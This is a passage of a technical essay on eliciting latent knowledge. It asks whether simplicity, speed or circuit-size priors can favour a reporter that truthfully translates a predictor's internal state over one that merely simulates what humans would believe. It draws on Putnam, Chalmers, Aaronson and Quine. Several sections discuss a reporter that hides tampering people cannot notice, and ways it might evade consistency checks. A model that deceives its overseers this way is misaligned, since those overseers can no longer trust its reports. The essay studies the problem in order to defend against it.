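Logic offers another way to look at the problem. An interpretation of a language specifies which object each name refers to and which objects each predicate is true of. Without an interpretation, a sentence is neither true nor false. On this view, training a reporter means searching for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, where the objects are parts of the predictor. *ELK Thought Dump* also treats the problem as one of semantics.

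Many interpretations will usually fit the labels. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 internal variables, each on or off, and the reporter can pick any two and answer "yes" when they are equal. There are 499,500 such pairs. If the variables are independent and each is on half the time, a given pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels, so we should expect about 488 pairs to match all ten. One of them might compare two unrelated variables, such as one for eggs and one for the weather.

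More labels quickly remove such accidents. With 30 labels, the expected number of accidental fits falls to about 1 in 2,000. Considering only short rules also helps. There are at most 2ⁿ rules of n bits, so somewhat more than n independent labels rule out nearly all the accidental fits among them. But more labels can't rule out the human simulator, because it agrees with every label the teacher would give.

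Requiring the reporter to be a translator wouldn't help either. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names and predicates, is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would say and then assign meanings to parts of the predictor so that the answer is true, if there are enough parts. Every answer would be true under the reporter's interpretation, but would contain only what the teacher already believed. (Hilary Putnam drew a similar conclusion about human language.) A length penalty counts against this reporter, which has to build an interpretation as well as imitate the teacher, but not against the plain human simulator.

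### More labelled cases

In the corridor, one label is enough. The agent can ask the designer whether new cell 500 counts as old cell 500, then go there if it does and to new cell 501 if it doesn't. The designer can answer because they understand both corridors. In the vault, however, people can't provide the labels that would separate the translator from the simulator.

A method called automated ontology identification would start with a question and a set of easy cases that people can label without error. It would have to return a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Every "yes" would be certain to be right, so we could add the new case to the easy set and repeat the process. If the method kept finding new cases until none were left, the final reporter would be right about everything.

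Labels from easy cases seem insufficient to identify the bridge the designer meant. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the last molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Whether mirroring matters depends on what we want from the dog or the diamond, and labels from ordinary cases may contain no information about that.

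This doesn't prove that the method is impossible. The process may stall, since a larger set of easy cases won't necessarily allow another safe step. The designer can also leave out cases in which the question has no settled answer, and let the reporter answer "ambiguous". An agent could then choose plans that keep the diamond in an ordinary, undisputed state. This seems a sensible way to use a reporter, but the reporter still has to recognise which unfamiliar changes make a case ambiguous, and whether mirroring a dog does so depends on what we want.

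### The history of a term

The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others learned it from them. A term's history can settle a question that its present use leaves open. In the corridor example, the designer's old notes might show which wall the count started from, and that would settle the translation regardless of which bridge is shorter.

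Researchers could follow each of a trained predictor's internal concepts from its first appearance in training. If the next batch of training data is about cats, they can look for a new part of the network that responds to cats, record what it represents, and use that record when they interpret later versions. This adds information that neither the finished predictor nor the teacher's answers contain. But people must be able to interpret the early versions correctly, since a reporter trained on their work would copy any systematic errors. The record also loses its value if training reorganises the network so suddenly that nobody can match old parts to new ones.

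### Assumptions about the designer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

One candidate is the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* combines this with a simplicity prior on utility functions, and measures how well a person pursues a utility function by how rarely a random policy would do as well. If one random policy in 2ᵏ does as well, we can score the utility function as k bits minus its length. A reversed reward, which favours making people ill, then scores badly because nearly every random policy does better on it than the person does. A reward of zero also scores badly, because all policies do equally well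 on it.

The reward for doing exactly what the person does is harder to rule out. Suppose the person makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices, and a program for their brain takes 1,000 bits. Only one random policy in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ makes all the same choices, so this reward scores about 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. Suppose also that a reasonable utility function takes 200 bits, and one random policy in 2³⁰⁰⁰ satisfies it as well as the person does. It scores only 3,000 − 200 = 2,800. If the brain took 4,000 bits, the reasonable function would score much higher than the reward for copying the person. The assumption rules out the reversed reward, but whether it rules out this one depends on how many choices we count.

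Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These goals are exact opposites, but either one explains the call.

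If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we could check whether the decision uses a variable called "cards" or one called "Bob's behaviour". But this check works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. To know that, we would already need a bridge from the states of Alice's brain to cards and people, so we can't use the check to choose that bridge.

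## Does charging for computing time pick better bridges?

A short program can run for a very long time, and K does not count running time, as Lu and Oliveira (2022) note in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*. The shortest bridge may therefore be too slow to use. In the long corridor, a program that receives both models could try every lookup table from new cells to old ones and keep the first that makes the fewest wrong predictions. This program would probably fit in a thousand bits, but there are about 10³⁰⁰³ tables, so no computer could finish the search.

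Penalizing computing time as well as length would count against such programs. It might also help with the vault. A length penalty can select the human simulator there over the direct translator, but a translator that is longer than the simulator could still be faster.

### Levin's Kt

In 1984 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the conditional version as

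Kt(x|y) = min(|p| + log₂ t),

where p is a program that prints x when given y, |p| is its length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. (They round the logarithm up.)

Taking the logarithm of the running time makes Kt a measure of how long a search for the program would take. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each n-bit program 2⁻ⁿ of its time. An n-bit program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ⁿ × t steps of the search, and the logarithm of that number is n + log₂ t.

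Kt removes the advantage of exhaustive search. Going through 10³⁰⁰³ tables adds about 9,976 bits, the same number needed to write out one table. The same holds for any search through all strings of n bits, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps and so adds at least n bits.

The charge for computing time is tiny for slow programs that a computer can still run. At a billion steps per second, a 10,000-bit map that takes a million steps finishes in a millisecond, while a 1,000-bit map that takes a trillion steps finishes in about 17 minutes.

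| Measure | Long map | Short map | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 10,000 | 1,000 | Short |
| Kt | 10,020 | 1,040 | Short |
| Length plus 1 bit per billion steps | 10,000 | 2,000 | Short |
| Length plus 1 bit per thousand steps | 11,000 | About 1 billion | Long |

Kt adds about 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion, so it still favors the short map by a wide margin. The short map would have to run for about 10²⁷¹⁵ steps to lose that advantage. A penalty proportional to the number of steps can reverse the order, but only if it adds more than one bit per 111 million steps or so. The designer could instead set a time limit and take the shortest map that meets it, whose length computer scientists write as Kᵗ. A limit of one second would exclude the short map.

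Kt's mild penalty on computing time also matters for the vault. Under one proposal that uses the same sum, a predictor knows the answer to a question if some program with length plus log-time below a limit L can work it out from the predictor's internal states. The limit is meant to exclude answers that follow from those states only in principle, such as the contents of an encrypted book. But trying every key of a 128-bit cipher adds only 128 bits for time, as much as 16 characters of Python. Any useful translator probably needs thousands of bits, and with a limit that high, the predictor would also count as knowing the encrypted book's contents.

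### Speed priors

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior that favours fast programs. The earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* postulates that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. It also gives a way to sample from the prior. One tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, allows the program 2ⁱ steps. One then tosses the coin again for each bit of the program, halving the time allowed whenever the machine needs another bit.

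For a particular program of n bits that needs t steps, the right bits come up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The initial time allowance must also be at least 2ⁿ × t, which has a probability of about 1/(2ⁿ × t). Multiplying the two probabilities gives a weight of about 2⁻²ⁿ/t, so the length counts twice. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) derives this formula and proposes a variant with weight 2⁻ⁿ/t, in which length counts once, as in Kt.

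Schmidhuber's prior therefore favors the short, slow map even more strongly than Kt does. It gives the short map a weight of about 2 to the power of minus 2,040 and the long one about 2 to the power of minus 20,020. The gap between these exponents is twice the gap between the maps' Kt values.

Filan and colleagues proved that both priors predict well when a program can produce the data in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. If the data contain no randomness, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of that length. For random data, they proved a bound for their variant but not for Schmidhuber's prior. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but no program can approximate either one closely in polynomial time. The proof, like Putnam's argument, constructs a sequence to defeat the predictor. These results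 are also about prediction, so they don't show which of two equally accurate bridges is the intended one.

A time limit doesn't make the best bridge easy to find either. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a string has a program of at most s bits that runs within t steps. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. In practice, a designer would have to compare whatever bridges a search found.

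### Counting gates

Circuit size is a stricter way to penalise computing time. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into output bits, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit has no loops, so each repetition of a step needs its own gates. Writing out the short map's trillion steps as a circuit takes at least about a trillion gates, whereas the long map needs roughly a million. Circuit size therefore favours the long map, unless a much smaller circuit can compute the short one.

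Storing the answers can make a circuit smaller. In the corridor, a table of about 10,000 bits replaces the whole search for the best table, which does no harm because the table covers every cell. In the vault, storing answers would be dangerous, because a reporter that stored the answers to the training questions would be useless on new cases.

Circuit size also breaks the tie between the two end merges in the corridor, but only because of how the designer happened to number the cells. If the cells are numbered from the left, using 10 bits each, the merge next to the right-hand wall changes the numbers of only two cells, 1,000 and 1,001, and a circuit of 14 AND, OR and NOT gates can do it. The merge next to the left-hand wall lowers the numbers of 999 cells, and the obvious circuit takes 56 gates. If the cells are numbered from the right, the left-hand merge takes 14 gates and the right-hand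 one takes 56.

### Is the translator faster than the simulator?

The human simulator may have to run a person's whole model of the world to answer even one question about the diamond, whereas the translator can look up the answer in the predictor's internal state. This suggests penalising reporters for the computation they do.

The translator is not always faster than the simulator, because looking up the answer takes longer in a larger predictor. Suppose the simulator always needs a trillion steps and the translator needs ten for every variable in the predictor. The translator is then 100 times faster with a billion variables but 100 times slower with 10¹³. Speed could be decisive only under a stricter charge than Kt, which adds fewer than 7 bits for a 100-fold increase in computing time, less than one character of Python.

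Christiano and colleagues reply that the computing time the simulator needs may not be constant. Drawing conclusions from evidence can be extremely hard, so a simulator with limited time makes mistakes, and it needs more time to make fewer. The predictor has already done this kind of work to predict the video, and the translator can reuse the results. A larger predictor will have done more of the work, so the translator's advantage might grow with the predictor.

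The argument fails if the training questions are too easy. If the simulator can answer all of them exactly in a trillion steps, it gains nothing from more computation, and the translator will be slower than the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Adding very hard questions won't necessarily help. For instance, neither reporter can read an encrypted message, so a question about its contents doesn't distinguish them. The designer needs questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and people must know the answers for certain. Switching to the translator must also save more time than any shortcut that would speed up the simulator.

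The simulator may be able to reuse the predictor's work too. If a guard is watching the screen, the predictor may have to compute what the guard believes in order to predict what the guard does. A reporter could then read that belief directly from the predictor. The penalty favours whichever answer takes less computation to read, and reading what someone believes may take less than reading what is true.

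To prevent this, the designer could also charge the reporter for the computation the predictor did to produce what the reporter reads. The predictor computes the theft of the diamond before it computes what the camera will show afterwards, so the translator could stop earlier than the simulator. But Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the order is reversed. A robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter would finish early if it answered "safe" as soon as it had shown either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

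They also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could notice it might give inconsistent answers in two nearly identical situations. To pass this check, a dishonest reporter would have to keep many stories consistent, so honesty might take less computation. But they suspect that some way of cheating would always exist, and that finding it might not get harder as the predictor grows, though they call this argument far from conclusive.

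*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that penalties on computing time can make the simulator's task harder and reduce the number of situations in which training selects it, but do not solve the problem in the worst case. It considers the speed penalty more promising than the length penalty and leaves open the possibility that a clever choice of training questions would make the speed penalty work. That seems fair for a penalty proportional to the amount of computation, but too optimistic for Kt, whose time penalty can be outweighed by a few characters of code.

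### The circuit distillation prior

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, is meant to give the translator a larger advantage. The idea is that the translator depends on almost everything in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs at most the part that models people.

Let f be a reporter, M the predictor and c(f) the number of gates in f's circuit. An ordinary circuit prior gives f a weight of 2^(-c(f)). The new prior first excludes any reporter that gets a training question wrong or gives inconsistent answers. It then multiplies the weight of each remaining reporter f by the probability that a predictor drawn at random from the circuit prior is M, given that f answers the training questions correctly with that predictor.

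Let m(f) be the number of gates in the smallest predictor with which f still answers those questions correctly. A random predictor works with f with a probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus m(f), and is M with a probability of 2 to the power of minus c(M). Dividing the second by the first and taking logarithms gives an extra cost of c(M) − m(f). Since c(M) is the same for every reporter, the prior in effect chooses the reporter with the lowest

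c(f) − m(f).

Suppose the predictor has 1,000 million gates, of which 100 million model people. The simulator has 50 million gates and the translator has 900 million, so the simulator would win on circuit size alone. The simulator needs only the predictor's model of people, so its score is 50 − 100, or −50 million. If the translator needs the whole predictor, its score is 900 − 1,000, or −100 million, which is lower, so it wins. In general, the translator wins if it exceeds the simulator by fewer gates than the predictor uses for everything other than people, which is 900 million here. A translator of 1,000 million gates would lose, so the prior can still fail when the predictor is small and the translation is complicated.

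The simulator could try to improve its score by making itself depend on the rest of the predictor.

- It could refuse to work unless the predictor has exactly 1,000 million gates. This would raise m(f) at almost no cost, but the score above is only an approximation. Under the exact rule, the simulator gains nothing, because knowing a predictor's size barely helps to identify which predictor it is.
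- It could store a copy of some of the predictor's gates and check that they match. Each gate it checks adds at least one gate to the simulator and only one to m(f), so this doesn't pay.
- It could use a clever test that identifies the predictor with far fewer gates than the predictor contains. If such a test exists, the translator's allowance shrinks from 900 million gates to the size of the test.

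If the designer chose M as the shortest predictor that fits the data, the clever test can't have a short description, because "the first predictor that passes this test" would then be a shorter description of M. So the test would need few gates but a long description, an unusual combination that makes it unlikely but not impossible.

The number of training questions seems to be a more serious limit. The definition of m(f) requires correct answers only to those questions, so a table of the answers, stored where the translator reads, could stand in for the predictor. For a million yes-or-no questions, the table needs about a million gates. The translator's score would then be about 899 million, and the proposal would select the simulator. Requiring the stand-in to predict the video as well as M does would rule out the table, but both reporters would then need roughly the whole predictor, and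 the translator would lose its advantage. The proposal therefore appears to need a training set comparable in size to the predictor.

### The choice of machine and the choice of costs

The ranking of bridges still depends on the description language when computing time is added to description length. The machine that prints a chosen bridge when its input is 0 also prints that bridge quickly, so using this machine can reverse a ranking under Kt just as it does under K.

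For well-designed machines, Kt is only slightly more sensitive to the choice of machine than K is. Lu and Oliveira describe machines that can imitate any other with a constant number of extra bits while increasing the running time from t to at most a constant times t log t. For a trillion steps, the factor of log t adds about 5 bits to Kt. Other machines may be slower. Filan and colleagues assume only that the time grows polynomially, and a machine that squares the running time would add about 40 bits instead of 5. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* concludes that using a different machine makes no essential difference to the speed prior, but it ignores constant factors, which can determine which of two bridges is preferred.

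A charge proportional to the number of steps is more sensitive to the choice of interpreter. An interpreter that makes every program 100 times slower also makes the charge for time 100 times larger relative to length. At one bit per billion steps, this slowdown would make the long map win instead of the short one.

Circuits do reduce the dependence. If each gate has at most two inputs, there are only 16 functions it can compute, so nobody can add a special gate that contains a favourite bridge. Each of the 16 can be built from at most four AND, OR and NOT gates, so allowing all of them can shrink a circuit by at most a factor of four. In the corridor, allowing all 16 reduces the two merges from 14 and 56 gates to 10 and 28, so the first merge is still smaller.

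But the designer still has to decide whether to count a circuit's size (its total number of gates) or its depth (the number of gates on its longest path), which measures the delay on hardware that works in parallel. A translator that checks 10¹³ variables for a diamond needs at least about 10¹³ gates, but if it checks them all at once and combines the results in pairs, the longest path through that part of the circuit is only about 44 gates. Counting depth would therefore give translation a small penalty even for a huge predictor, but it would do the same for exhaustive search, because adding enough gates can make a deep search shallow.

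The result also depends on how the inputs are written, as the numbering of the cells showed. A designer can choose how to number a corridor, but training determines how a predictor's internal state represents a diamond. A translator may need many more gates for one representation than for another that contains the same information.

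## Can a complicated enough bridge make any system mean anything?

A goal can refer to a computation. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, for example, an agent that wants diamonds tries to get the universe to run a program for a world with a lot of diamond. To tell whether a physical object runs that program, the agent needs a bridge from the object's states to the program's. Some philosophers have argued that if any map can serve as the bridge, an ordinary rock already runs every program. The agent could then treat any rock as achieving its goal.

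### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave a detailed version of this argument in 1988, and David Chalmers (1996) reconstructs it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam starts with machines that take no input, so each state has only one possible successor.

Suppose a machine goes from state A to B to C and back to A, and a rock lies on the ground from 12:00 to 12:06. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let r₁ be the set of all physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No physical state belongs to two of these sets, so we can pair each set with the state the machine should be in during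 that minute.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ |
| Machine | A | B | C | A | B | C |

We can now define the rock as being in state a when it is in r₁ or r₄, in state b when it is in r₂ or r₅, and in state c when it is in r₃ or r₆. For these six minutes, the rock goes from a to b to c and back to a, as the machine's rule requires. The same method works for any other machine without inputs, since we only have to group the sets differently.

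John Searle (1990) made a similar claim with less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle's example is a wall that runs the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. In Searle's argument, a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but that a deeper problem would remain. Nothing in the physics of a voltage makes it a 0 or a 1, so someone has to assign the symbols. That seems right, but it shows only that a computation needs a map from physical states to symbols, and some maps may still be better than others.

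### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it passes through the right states and would also have made the right moves in other circumstances. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:02, the rock might have entered a physical state outside all six sets, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify what would have followed. The machine may also have states it doesn't visit on this run. If its rule includes a move from D to E, some state of the rock must correspond to D and lead to one that corresponds to E.

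These requirements are easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's successive states to the machine's states A, B, C, A and so on, and with the dial at 2, we match them to D, E and whatever follows. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every machine without inputs, and concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind.

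Requiring a system to respond to inputs does not fully solve this problem. If a device keeps a record of everything it has received, we can match each possible record to the state a given machine would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs 0 whatever happens. If it has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

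### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers's solution describes a computation by the states of several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Each part's next state may depend on the present states of all the others. The regions must respond correctly to every combination of states, including those that never occur.

A device that only keeps records can still meet this condition, but its regions must store a huge amount of information. Each region has to record the previous states of all the regions, because otherwise the map couldn't determine which state that region should now represent. With three parts of two states each, each region needs 2³ = 8 possible states after one step, 2⁹ = 512 after two, and 2²⁷, or about 134 million, after three. After 100 steps, each region would have to store about 5 × 10⁴⁷ bits. In general, n parts with k states each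 require k to the power of nᵗ states per region after t steps.

Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could qualify in this way, but admits that impossibly large ones still meet the definition. The definition may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its variables from place to place while a program runs.

Dividing the rock into separate regions doesn't stop Putnam's method from reproducing a single run. Each region is itself a rock, so the method applies to each, and we can interpret whatever happens at their borders as the signals they exchange. But the method seems to fail for the other combinations, because a change in one region would have to change its neighbours in exactly the right way, and nothing about an ordinary rock makes that likely.

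### Rival readings that survive

Even if rocks don't run every program, a system may run more than one. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the theories meant to block Putnam's result still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement many computations and sees no threat in this, as long as the object doesn't implement all of them.

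Even two possible bridges can be too many for an agent with a goal. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high maps to 1 and low to 0, this is an AND gate. If high maps to 0 and low to 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. Both maps are correct for every input, and they take the same number of bits to describe and the same time to apply. If the agent's goal is to build AND gates, it will build the wrong device if it uses one of these maps, and no limit on complexity will identify which one.

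We could settle how to decode a manufactured chip by reading its designer's documents. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, distinguish computers whose builders chose the decoding in advance from systems such as brains and insect colonies, where a scientist has to infer or impose one. They imagine that humanity finds an alien computer together with its manual, so we would know how to read it even though no human built it.

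Researchers disagree about whether we need a general rule for telling good maps from bad ones. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel compares computational descriptions to counting. The same object is 52 cards or one deck, and the number we want depends on the question. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini reply in the same exchange that counting divides an object into real parts, whereas the labels on Putnam's rock reflect nothing about its structure. In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, they require the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states do. The rock seems to fail this test because r₄ reveals that the machine is in A for the second time, which A alone does not.

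Curtis-Trudel's approach works well when people know what they are asking. But an agent that has inherited the goal "build AND gates" doesn't know whether its designer counted high voltage as 1, and it needs a bridge to find that out.

### How long is the deviant map?

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) applies description length to this problem. An interpretation consists of one function from physical states to machine states and another from the machine's inputs to physical interventions. Millhouse requires an interpretation to get the counterfactuals right, then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity.

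A map from a rock's microscopic states to a machine's states would be enormous if it listed them all, but it doesn't have to be a list, so a preference for simplicity may not rule it out. For an object with a clock, the map can be a program that reads the time, runs the machine for that many steps and reports the machine's state. This program is only slightly longer than a description of the machine. If the agent uses the conditional measure K(φ given M₀ and M₁), where M₀ is the program the agent is looking for, the description adds no length because M₀ is already given. The map then needs only a short instruction to read the clock and run M₀.

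A map of a few dozen characters would then be enough to interpret a wristwatch as running a simulation full of diamonds. A real computer that runs the simulation might need a longer map, because the map has to specify how the computer arranges its memory. So for machines without inputs, where a clock and a dial satisfy the counterfactuals, choosing the shortest map could favour the watch. The watch's map is slow, though, because it has to run the whole simulation itself. Researchers who match the inside of a neural network to an algorithm face a similar problem if they put no limit on the map.

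### The chess-playing waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) uses this kind of measure to answer Putnam and Searle. Suppose a waterfall can start in any of 1,000 states, each of which leads to a different final state. We can interpret it as carrying out any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. To do this, we number the initial states in any order, then give each final state the number that the rearrangement assigns to the initial state it came from. Specifying the labels on the final states takes about 8,530 bits, the same as specifying an arbitrary rearrangement directly, so the water contributes nothing to the computation.

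Aaronson then asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need one procedure that encodes the position as an initial state of the water and another that decodes the final state as a move. With both procedures and a simulation of the waterfall, we would have a chess program. Therefore

K(chess given the waterfall) ≤ L(encoding) + L(decoding) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions that join the pieces. If nothing about falling water helps with chess, the left-hand side is about the length of the shortest chess program, and the two maps together can't be much shorter than that.

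Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar computing time and memory. With a chess computer, by contrast, turning a position into electrical signals and a signal back into a move takes very little work, while choosing the move takes a lot, so the machine must be doing most of the work.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the point with a list of whole numbers. If we match each number N to the Nth step of a computation, the list "implements" that computation just as the rock does, although we have only written out the steps.

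The limit on time has to be strict. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play is quite short, but Aaronson estimates that the search would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Levin's Kt would add only about 200 bits for that time.

### Which hardness assumptions does the reply need?

For chess on boards of every size, part of the reply rests on a theorem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and EXP is the class that it can solve in exponential time. Perfect chess on an n-by-n board is among the hardest problems in EXP, and P is known to be smaller than EXP. Suppose an ordinary computer can simulate the waterfall in polynomial time. If both maps also ran in polynomial time, the whole procedure would solve chess in polynomial time, which is impossible. At least one of the maps must therefore be slow. (If simulating the water required a quantum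 computer, we would also have to assume that quantum computers can't solve such problems in polynomial time.)

The theorem doesn't cover easier computations, such as sorting a list, because a polynomial-time map could sort the list itself. Complexity theorists had the same trouble defining the hardest problems within P. If a translation between two problems may use polynomial time, it can ignore the second problem and solve the first, so every problem in P counts as one of the hardest. One remedy is to limit the translation's working memory to about log n bits for an input of n bits. This helps only if some problems in P need more memory than that, which Aaronson describes as strongly believed but unproved.

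The theorem also doesn't cover chess on an ordinary board, because even 10⁶⁰ steps is a fixed number. For that board, the reply depends on Aaronson's conjecture that waterfalls don't help with chess.

None of this depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The proof that P is smaller than EXP doesn't use the hypothesis, and a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't imply that a small memory suffices for everything in P or that waterfalls help with chess.

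### Encrypted minds

If a process means something only when an efficient map can decode it, encryption could remove its meaning. Jessica Taylor (2025) argues against that conclusion in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without the key. In a toy version for addition, the key is 37 and we encrypt a number by adding the key to it. The numbers 5 and 8 become 42 and 45. A computer adds these to get 87, and we subtract 37 twice to get 13. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any computation, and Taylor assumes that at least one of them is secure even against quantum computers. This is unproved, and it can be true only if P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

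Taylor starts from the premise that a digital simulation of a brain can be conscious. Now encrypt the simulation and keep the key beside the computer. Taylor considers a company that does this to simulated workers, hoping to get their work without their having any experience of it, and finds it dubious that encryption would make that difference. Next, move the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the computer. No single centimetre seems able to end the worker's experience. Finally, destroy the key. If that ended the experience, a mind would depend on a distant event that makes no difference to anything it does. Taylor concludes that the encrypted mind is probably still conscious, although nobody could efficiently work out its beliefs from the physical state of the computer. Aaronson had raised the same question in a talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective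 Experience?*

A reader objected that a rainbow's appearance may also be impossible to compute efficiently from the positions of all the particles, yet nobody thinks rainbows are more than physics. Taylor replied that it is unclear whether the rainbow is that hard to compute, and that the same explanation should cover both cases. Another reader suggested replacing the mind with a simulated robot that keeps track of its surroundings, and using Kolmogorov complexity to exclude absurd maps from the physical state to what the robot knows.

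That suggestion works better than it might appear, because a map can take little computation to use and still be very hard to find. Suppose the key and the decryption program take 10,000 bits each. A map with the key built in is then about 20,000 bits longer than the map for an unencrypted mind, and it runs fast. Destroying the last copy of the key changes neither the map's length nor its speed. Taylor's argument concerns a single map that would find the minds in any physical state. Such a map can't have every key built in, so it would have to break the encryption.

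The encrypted mind is therefore quite unlike the waterfall. If the computer's memory held random bits, a map this short would have practically no chance of decoding them into a detailed life, unless the map contained a program for that life. Limiting the computation needed to use a map would exclude the waterfall but admit the encrypted mind, and limiting the computation needed to find the map would exclude both. The difficulty of finding the map is still a serious problem for a designer, because a predictor could represent the diamond in a form readable by a short, fast translator that no feasible search would discover.

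### Where to set the limit

Any fixed limit on the bridge's length in bits would be arbitrary and would depend on the description language. A limit high enough to admit the encrypted mind would probably also admit a waterfall whose decoder searches every line of play.

Polynomial time is a less arbitrary boundary. Aaronson describes how Alan Cobham used a few axioms about arithmetic and repetition to define exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, without mentioning computers. But the boundary applies only to infinite families of questions, and a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family of questions about large numbers in general, which people find hard, and to the family about large numbers that end in 0, which is trivial. A designer with one predictor and one question about a diamond would have to choose which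 family to use.

We can avoid both problems by comparing the length and computing time the map needs with what we would need to get the same answers without the system. The chess computer saves nearly all the work, while the waterfall saves none. The encrypted computer saves the work of simulating a brain. This test uses no fixed number of bits, but the choice of language and hardware can still decide close cases, and someone has to decide how much computing time counts as equal to one bit.

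The test excludes bridges that do all the computation themselves, but both readings of the electronic gate pass it. In the vault example, the direct translator passes because it reads the diamond's position from the predictor. The human simulator also passes, because it gets the predicted video from the predictor instead of computing it.

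## Are rival translations of a language equally simple?

The electronic gate has two correct readings because a change in one term compensates for a change in another. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that the same can happen when translating a whole language. Two translation manuals could fit everything that speakers say and do, yet differ on what the speakers' words refer to. A manual is a bridge between languages, so we can ask whether the intended one is shorter than its rivals.

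### Radical translation

Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, a task he calls radical translation. (Programs that learn to translate without parallel texts are in a similar position.) A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether speakers agree.

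The linguist also has to guess which sounds express agreement, and the shortest guess may be wrong. Quine (1968) points out in *Replies* that the Japanese "hai" corresponds to "yes" after an affirmative question but to "no" after a negative one. Asking more questions would expose such a mistake.

Observing when speakers say "gavagai" would not show whether it means "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", where a stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Whenever speakers see a rabbit, they also see a part of one and a stage of one. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit points at all three.

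### Changing one word and adjusting the others

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit in the morning, points to it again in the evening, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker says yes. The answer seems to exclude rabbit stages, since the morning stage and the evening stage are different things, but this conclusion depends on the linguist's decision about which word means "same".

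| "Gavagai" | "Is the same as" | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Is the same as | Yes |
| Rabbit stage | Is the same as | No |
| Rabbit stage | Is a stage of the same animal as | Yes |

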